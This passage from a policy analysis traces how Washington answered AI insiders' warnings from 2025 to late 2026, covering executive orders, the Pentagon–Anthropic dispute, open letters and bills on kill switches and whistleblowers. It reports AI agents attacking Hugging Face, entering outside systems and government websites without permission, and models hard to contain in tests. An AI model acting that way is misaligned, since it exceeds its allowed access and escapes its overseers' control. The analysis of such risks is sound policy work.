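| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | No mention, except in the title of the repealed order | Goal of "global AI dominance"; China not named | None listed |
| JD Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025 | Safety concerns remain, but opportunity comes first | Heavy regulation could cripple the industry; authoritarian partners are a trap | Guarding AI and chips from theft and military misuse |
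| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Comparison with adversaries' systems; resistance to foreign regulation | Voluntary testing; checks on foreign AI for hidden back doors |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks | An explicit race with China; fewer rules and faster permits | Government evaluation of frontier models; tighter enforcement of chip export controls |
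| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Children, copyright and censorship; nothing on catastrophe | A race with "adversaries" that needs light regulation | None |

In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to find everything done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new goal and to suspend, revise or rescind it. He also told them to write an action plan within 180 days.

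*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the Commerce Department was turning the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a deeper shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competition. MacKenzie is right about misuse, since the centre still tests for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities. Carvao has the better case on loss of control, since the department mentioned covert, malicious behaviour by AI only when describing adversaries' systems, thirteen months before OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face.

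The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) included a section on testing frontier models for national security risks, which Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The plan also recommended research into how to understand and control AI systems, mainly because the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can explain. But its goals were not binding, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery noted in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025).

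### The administration's reasons

Trump's main reason was that leading in AI would keep the country secure. At the start of the Action Plan, he called it a "national security imperative" to keep unchallenged technological dominance while competitors race to exploit AI. In his fullest argument, the December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that the technology was still in its earliest days and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He accused Biden of trying to paralyse the industry and credited his own removal of barriers with trillions of dollars of investment.

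He argued that fifty sets of state rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating business beyond their borders. He also said some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. For example, he said a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might make a model give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. He asked for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard that would also protect children and copyright, prevent censorship and safeguard communities.

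Under Trump's executive order, until Congress passed a national AI law, the Justice Department would sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department would withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it judged onerous. Trump was trying to get by executive action some of what the Senate had refused in July, when it voted against a moratorium on state AI laws. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, so a federal disclosure duty remained possible.

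Vance said in Paris that gatherings about new technology tend to be too risk-averse, and that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The United States then declined to sign a joint statement that more than 60 countries supported, according to the Associated Press (2025). Vance also told governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety regulation, and to ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

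Several of these reasons, such as the burden on start-ups, don't depend on China. In the terms of the threshold model, nearly all of them raise the cost of acting or the feared loss to a rival, but have little bearing on p, the probability that a warning is true. Vance's point about established companies is the exception, because it gives officials a principled reason to discount an executive's warning, particularly when the executive also asks for rules.

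### Warnings under Trump, to June 2026

In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said that the pace of AI development terrified him and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In a letter announcing his departure the next month, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other crises.

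Warnings from executives drew a more direct reaction. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that compared AI systems to creatures their makers don't fully understand, and said he was afraid. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. Sacks was applying Vance's test by questioning Anthropic's motives, and he gave no reason to think that Clark was wrong about the systems.

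Amodei then based a warning on rivalry with China. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, among its more powerful, to approved Chinese customers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He wanted a security measure against the rival the administration named most often and wasn't asking anyone in America to slow down, but the administration went ahead. This is evidence against the idea that race framing alone determines policy. The administration argued that exports would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so race framing could support either policy. The sales also had commercial value, with the government taking a share of the revenue.

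The administration took Anthropic's next warning seriously. When the company held back its Mythos model in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to discuss the risk to their systems. By June Trump had signed the order that set up voluntary review of new models. Unlike the earlier warnings, this one was about misuse of a finished model that officials could test, and Anthropic was giving up sales to make the point. It also concerned bank computers that officials were already responsible for protecting. All of these differences probably helped, but one case isn't enough to show how much each mattered.

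### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The harshest official response to an insider in this period came from a contract dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company's models later ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI suppliers accept any lawful use of their systems.

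Amodei refused, arguing that AI made it possible to assemble scattered personal data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The second argument is an insider warning in the strict sense, because the head of a frontier company was telling officials that his own product was dangerous for that use.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, that the law already limited what it could do, and that a contractor could not veto lawful military decisions. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to comply. If it refused, he threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply chain risk. That designation is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American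 company. About an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Hegseth announced the designation, which put the company's business with other defence contractors at risk.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was probably retaliating against the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause a parallel designation, made under a different statute, while the case continued.

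The government's case is stronger than the label makes it look. A military may refuse a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, and most voters would probably prefer elected officials to set the rules for weapons. But the government could have refused to buy from Anthropic without the designation. Hours after the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Perhaps OpenAI accepted weaker wording, or perhaps officials objected to Anthropic more than to its conditions. Either way, officials can also respond to a warning by penalising the company that gave it, a response not among the six set out earlier. Other companies could see that Anthropic was penalised for refusing, so the next executive with doubts about a military use has a reason to keep them private.

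### How far the comparison can go

Congress passed no binding law on frontier AI after the insider warnings of 2024, and it had still passed none by June 2026. The change of government in January 2025 therefore cannot explain why warnings failed to produce such a law, because they had already failed to do so before then.

The government's response became stronger in at least one respect after January 2025. Biden's officials collected reports and arranged voluntary tests but never forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. Trump's officials forced such a withdrawal through export controls in June 2026. This was the most intrusive intervention in either period, even though the Trump administration rejected regulation in principle.

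Three other things changed along with the president. The warnings became less about contracts and secrecy and more about what particular models could do. The models also became more capable. In September 2024 Saunders pointed to a new OpenAI model that could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and by April 2026 Mythos could carry out a long attack on a corporate network. Finally, Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, the month Biden left office, so Blumenthal lost his chairmanship.

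Comparing the government's responses at two dates could be misleading. In the threshold model, an official who thinks a warning has a 0.04 probability of being right and has no fear of China does nothing. Suppose that two years later the evidence has raised the probability to 0.5 and the official now fears a loss of 30 to China. The official adopts a security measure. Someone who compared the two dates might conclude that fear of China led to the measure, when the evidence did and the fear prevented a halt.

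The before-and-after comparison is much more convincing over short periods. AI systems were no safer on 20 January 2025 than the day before, and no new evidence had refuted the insiders, so the repeal of Biden's reporting duty resulted from the change of president. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous July. The same reasoning doesn't work for the order of June 2026, which came after seventeen months of new models and new warnings.

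The shift from "safety" to "security" is harder to attribute to Trump's party, because Britain's Labour government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. British ministers may have been following Washington, but officials of different parties may also have found cyberattacks and weapons easier to act on than loss of control over AI.

The request to protect employees who report dangers that are not yet illegal spans both periods. The June 2024 signatories made it when Democrats held the presidency and the Senate. In May 2025, four months into Trump's term, Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the most detailed federal bill to grant this protection. In June 2026, he and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

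## The warnings of July to December 2026 and how Washington answered

In the second half of 2026, insiders who had mostly been asking for the right to speak began asking the government to help them slow down. They could also point to accidents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and in the following months OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed other cases of their agents entering or probing outside systems without permission. The warnings and the accidents came so close together that it is hard to tell which officials were responding to.

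### A letter about slowing down later

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the option in case it became necessary.

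The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. That made signing much safer than in 2024, when all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Because signing a letter that your employer supports carries little risk, an official learns less from a signature than from a resignation. The signatories were also a small share of staff. By one count, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who do no research, so the share among researchers was probably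 higher.

The organisers got so many signatures partly by describing the danger vaguely. The signatories said that society might need time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from models breaking out of test environments to machines replacing humanity. He also thought security measures would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself. thezvi agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but thought the signatures justified it. However, an official could fund some security measures and claim to have answered the letter without building any means of slowing AI development.

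The signatories answered the race argument by proposing to include China in the agreement. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thought a commitment by the United States and China would be enough to start with. The threshold model represents this case by setting the feared loss to a rival to zero.

The administration was already willing to delay products, though not necessarily to slow research. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed offline for several weeks because of the export order, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. In August, David Sacks attacked a proposal for an industry regulator that would test models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and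 said that "China's gonna win if we do this". The quotations come from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that praises him. The letter contained no request for tests before release, so his objection about queues doesn't apply to it, though the one about China might.

### September

Coxon's resignation on 8 September got far more attention than the letter, and he said what the letter left out. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so wanted to get there first. He was hopeful about American companies agreeing on a pace, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement more feasible. He wrote that preventing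 a global race might require something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

His evidence was mostly about what his colleagues believed. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. But he worried about what would happen as the pressure increased, and he thought people were using fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

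Some colleagues quickly confirmed Coxon's account of their fears. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". These replies are good evidence that Coxon was describing a real belief among the people who build AI, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true.

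Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", followed on 12 September. He asked the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Altman agreed the same day and promised to do the same. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The commitment matters because outside evaluators may find something embarrassing, a risk that endorsing the essay does not carry.

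Other warnings had stayed inside the companies, where officials could not weigh them. On 29 September the New York Times described how OpenAI staff had complained that the company was not supervising its model tests closely enough. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of the story, executives dismissed the complaints to keep launches on time. Aschenbrenner had described something similar in 2024. An official who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought its staff more confident than they were.

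The next day Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He warned that they would then have swarms of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

### The answers in Washington

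Officials answered the warnings in four ways, often in the same statement: they said that China would win, that the other party was to blame, that the people giving the warnings had selfish motives, and that the danger was or wasn't real.

Mike Johnson made the argument about China most clearly. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said on 13 September. He did not deny the danger, adding that the government also had to make sure models were safe. But he was objecting to a moratorium, the strongest remedy on offer, while Amodei had asked for a slower pace. The positions of Coxon and Bernie Sanders were closer to a moratorium.

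Trump invoked China in several ways when answering the warnings. In Ireland on 13 September, he acknowledged that some regulation might be necessary but said "whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). The next day he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. The Los Angeles Times took this as an accusation that China was behind the conspiracy, though in the words it quotes Trump claims only that China benefits. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States led China "by a lot" and should therefore not cooperate with it on AI (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

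That last argument is odd, because if the lead is large, a short pause shouldn't let China overtake the US, and the feared loss in the threshold model should be small. Trump's conclusion makes sense if he thinks the lead would disappear quickly, or if he wants the largest possible lead and not just a safe one.

The second kind of response was partisan. On 19 September Trump blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for concern about AI risk and data centres, and on 26 September he compared the warnings to fears about global warming. Democrats were partisan too. Chuck Schumer said warning bells were ringing and "the Trump administration is looking the other way". Barack Obama urged Democrats at a fundraiser to take up the issue. Hillary Clinton said AI was becoming "too dangerous" for partisanship to paralyse Washington, but in the same interview she told the government to "get off of the lies". She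 also wanted a plan to enlist China, which few other senior politicians treated as a possible partner.

The third kind of response questioned the motives behind the warnings. Trump said Amodei was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", and the Defense Department posted a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sacks, who still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the most detailed argument. He wrote that companies can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models are frightening. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel, and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability because a cyberattack by their products could cost them huge sums in court.

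Trump denied the danger itself without giving reasons. He told reporters that people were raising "things that won't happen" and told a technology conference in Los Angeles that "the robots will not be taking over". But he also said at the conference that "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

Members of Congress were more willing to believe the warnings. Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI the day after Coxon's posts. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said lawmakers had to "act urgently", and Hawley responded by holding the hearing at which Kokotajlo spoke. But belief didn't follow party lines exactly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes an unnamed senior Democrat on a House committee who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought extreme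 predictions usually damage their makers' credibility. Republican Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill to require shutdown mechanisms for AI, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said "we need AI to flourish".

None of these replies engaged much with the insiders' main argument that AI systems doing AI research could improve faster than people can check them. Even if Sacks's accusation against Amodei was correct, that wouldn't make the models any safer. The unnamed Democrat, whose party supposedly favours such warnings, did at least address whether Coxon was right.

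### October to early December

On 5 October insiders took their warnings to the New York City Council. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that misaligned AI could eventually be a greater threat than China's AI ambitions, and that the United States could be "racing to build" its own adversary (RTTNews, 2026). In the terms of securitization theory, he accepted that America's survival was at stake but identified the enemy as misaligned AI instead of China. Coxon and Kokotajlo also testified. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered questions under oath, and Google's Alice Friend supported a comprehensive federal framework. SpaceXAI, Musk's company, did not attend despite a subpoena. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, criticised the industry's reliance on voluntary safeguards, but a city council has little power over how companies train models.

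In November, unnamed insiders told Axios that the newest unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to contain in internal tests, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to train new models at all. PJ Media's *AI Companies Are Building Models They Barely Understand and Can't Control* (2026) discussed these warnings and concluded that "we have no choice but to listen". PJ Media is a conservative outlet, so Trump's cue to his party had evidently not persuaded everyone on his side.

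Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself and that humanity should not accept a "handover" of society to it. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would need to give such warnings before Congress regulated the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She wanted to pause advanced AI development without waiting until 2027.

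On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most computationally intensive stage of building a model, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company needed the time to improve security and alignment.

He also asked Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Anthropic already waited 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, except in safety work. Amodei wanted a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His proposal falls between a security measure and a training halt, because people could keep developing new models during the wait,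 but without the newest model's help.

Trump's position had changed little. On 1 December the commentator Bill O'Reilly said that Trump was "not scared" of AI and worried more that China would turn it into a weapon and dominate the world. O'Reilly also said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed AI legislation. Neither claim is a commitment from Trump, who still preferred voluntary safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026).

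### Did the warners have something to gain?

Some did. A comparison of four people who gave warnings suggests that the objection about motive is stronger against the executives than against those who left.

| Warner | What the warner gave up | What the warner could gain | How officials responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | His job, and shares due to vest in about two months | Publicity | Dozens of members of Congress called for action; New York's council heard him |
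| Kokotajlo | Risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 | Publicity for his nonprofit | Hawley's subcommittee and New York's council heard him |
| Amodei | Some control over who sees Anthropic's systems; later, at least six weeks of progress | Rules or an agreed pace that protect Anthropic's lead | Trump and Sacks attacked him; the White House later signed an accord with his company |
| Altman | A stock market listing in 2026, postponed to 2027 | Less pressure from rivals, protection from liability | The White House signed the same accord with his company |

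Coxon gave up less than some headlines suggested, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and its employees must stay for six before their shares vest. But he left with no financial interest in the company's value, so the theory that he was marketing its products is hard to believe, though his motive matters less than whether he was right.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei from the other political direction. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. A company in that position might be happy for everyone to slow down. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern could be genuine, but he concludes that companies should not regulate themselves. Sacks distrusts Amodei for similar reasons but concludes that the government shouldn't create a regulator,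 because the companies would control it. Since they want opposite policies, an official can't choose between them on the basis of distrust alone.

The strongest part of Sacks's argument is his challenge to the companies to slow down alone. Anyone who believes their product could kill people has a reason to stop making it, whatever their competitors do. The companies answer that a rival would take the lead, and the race model shows why that concern is legitimate. They also have reason to worry about antitrust law. In September four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken that law by coordinating a slowdown. The lawsuit may fail, and Sacks could reply that a company acting alone needs no antitrust protection.

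Sacks's two arguments are also in tension. In August he said that testing models before release would let China win, but in September he said he would support companies that chose to slow down. A delay sets a company back by the same number of weeks whoever orders it. He could answer that when one company slows down, the others preserve America's lead, whereas a government rule delays them all. In that case, he would not object to a worried company stopping, provided that its American competitors carried on.

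By the end of November Anthropic had done roughly what Sacks proposed. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a lead that size. This is real evidence of sincerity, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may also have needed the time for commercial reasons. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposed a broad federal override of state AI laws. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would probably have supported one.

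Officials treated the warners differently, but not according to how much each had given up. If sincerity had been the test, Coxon should have persuaded the White House more than Amodei did. Instead, Trump mocked Amodei on 14 September and signed the accord with Anthropic and five other companies 15 days later. Gold (2026) described the executives' welcome as warm in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*. Executives can promise to change how their companies behave, and a former researcher can't. Power over the models therefore seems to explain who got into the White House better than credibility does.

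Trump's warning that "Leakers" should "BEWARE" made it even harder for officials to get evidence. Coxon could quit and give his opinion without revealing company secrets. Someone with documents showing that a company had ignored a danger would be much more useful to officials, but would also have more reason to fear Trump's threat.

### Warnings or accidents?

OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became public about a week before the July letter and about seven weeks before Coxon resigned. Between the disclosure and the resignation, Washington did fairly little that was new. Moran and Democrat Ted Lieu worked on their shutdown bill shortly after the attack (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The government also introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, but Trump had ordered one in June, before the attack.

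Then Coxon posted his thread, and within three days dozens of members of Congress were demanding action. On this evidence, a personal warning got more attention from politicians than an arguably more alarming accident. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, plausibly explains this by suggesting that the average member of Congress had probably known little about what was going on. A warning that "it could kill us all" is easier to understand than a report about an escaped evaluation.

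But three things weaken the comparison. Congress was in recess for much of the time between the attack and Coxon's posts, and an election was approaching when he wrote them. Anthropic disclosed another unauthorised intrusion the day after he resigned. Coxon also cited the Hugging Face attack himself, so it may be why people believed him. An official who thought a warning like his far-fetched in June had good reason to reconsider by September.

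The reasons politicians gave suggest that warnings and accidents played different roles. Supporters of narrower measures mostly cited accidents. Democrat Josh Gottheimer, for example, defended a bill on tracking AI agents by saying that AI systems had already hacked organisations "on autopilot". Ansari cited warnings when she demanded a pause. Kokotajlo used an accident to make his forecast more believable. Sanders cited both in early December, when he called AI a national emergency and pointed to scientists' fears, AI-assisted cyberattacks and recent outages in air travel, banking and email, according to NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'*.

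Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had said in November that officials had investigated the outages and found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by another state. JD Vance told Fox News that "we don't see a crisis coming down". If Clayton was right, the outages were ordinary failures that Sanders treated as evidence about AI, or at least as a sign of what AI could do.

The best test of the White House's response is whether Trump changed course when the evidence got stronger. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, he still called a takeover a hoax. On 26 September, a day after news that OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The closest he came to changing course was signing the accord on 29 September. That was 17 days after Amodei's essay and four days after the news about government websites,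 so either could have prompted it. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) says the accord came on the heels of the essay, but it bases the link between them on the order of events and quotes no official who gave the essay as a reason.

In November, Trump's AI task force met to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, and national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The administration announced no mandatory reporting. But Trump had dismissed only AI takeover as a hoax, not accidents or attacks, so he could let his officials improve reporting without conceding anything to Coxon or Amodei.

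## What votes, bills and elections show about party lines

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, agreed with Cruz on a shorter ban and then changed her mind. On 1 July she and Democrat Maria Cantwell moved to strike the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

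Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, so senators agreed less than the count suggests. The vote had little to do with insider warnings, since most of the argument was about children, copyright and the powers of states. But senior administration officials had backed the moratorium, seventeen Republican governors had opposed it, and Republican senators sided with the governors.

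The split was still evident in December 2025, when Trump targeted state AI laws by executive order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, objected within hours. The question of whether federal law should override state law has since divided both parties and delayed more than one safety bill.

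### A bill to protect the people who warn

Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act concerns insiders most directly. He introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz (US Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

The act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they could report security lapses that might let a foreign entity acquire AI technology, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and a worker whose employer retaliated could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's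 *S. 1792*. The act doesn't list the public as a recipient, so it would probably not cover a thread on X like Jacob Coxon's, even if the thread were more specific.

Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by another Republican, Bill Cassidy. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Thirteen months after its introduction, the bill had not moved past that referral.

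In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November. Legal 500 does not name an objector, so the failure can't be attributed to either party. The earlier delay doesn't look partisan either, because a Republican introduced the bill, its sponsors were evenly split between the parties, and it sat in a committee chaired by a Republican.

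### Two House bills from July 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of AI legislation in June 2026. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

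The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Frontier developers would have to disclose details of their models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents, and independent organisations would review their work. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

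The exchange made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and AI safety advocates, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). They had reason to worry, since a state that gives up a law gets nothing back if the federal rule is weak. Trahan argued that her bill would at least put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than inside the national security agencies.

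On the same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to include a way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. This would give the government direct power over runaway systems. At present, its realistic option against an unwilling operator is to seek a court order.

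According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), both bills came two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and on the day of the admission Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment. The accident may have sped the bills up, but it can't have inspired the FRONTIER Act, because most of the act was already in the June draft.

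### Republicans blocking Republicans

By September some senators were trying to bypass the Senate's normal timetable. On 16 September, two days after Trump called an AI takeover a hoax, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require a shutdown mechanism in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. Kennedy warned that self-improving AI could escape human control, so he evidently accepted at least part of the insiders' warnings.

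Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he argued that Congress didn't understand the technology well enough and that an open-ended mandate might reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which Kennedy turned down because another study could mean more delay. Paul's concern about breadth is fair for a short bill that had skipped committee, although a clearer definition of "advanced" could address much of it. None of his reported reasons involved China.

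Cruz made the next objections. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that on 29 September he blocked the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill from Warner, a Democrat. The article relies on Warner's office for the objector's name. The next day Cruz blocked a bill from Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's coverage. His reasons may have differed, but a committee chairman negotiating his own AI bill has an obvious motive to keep other people's bills off the floor.

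That negotiation was more ambitious than Cruz's reputation would suggest. He, John Thune and Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from Reuters, whose sources were aides and a lobbyist. Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear risks, which are forms of misuse. The draft would also override state AI laws.

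The talks had stopped by the end of September. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, which Klobuchar wanted government experts to verify. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was outside the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Cruz said he was frustrated and that, without agreement, the committee could take up the bill only in the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He had cancelled a committee session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

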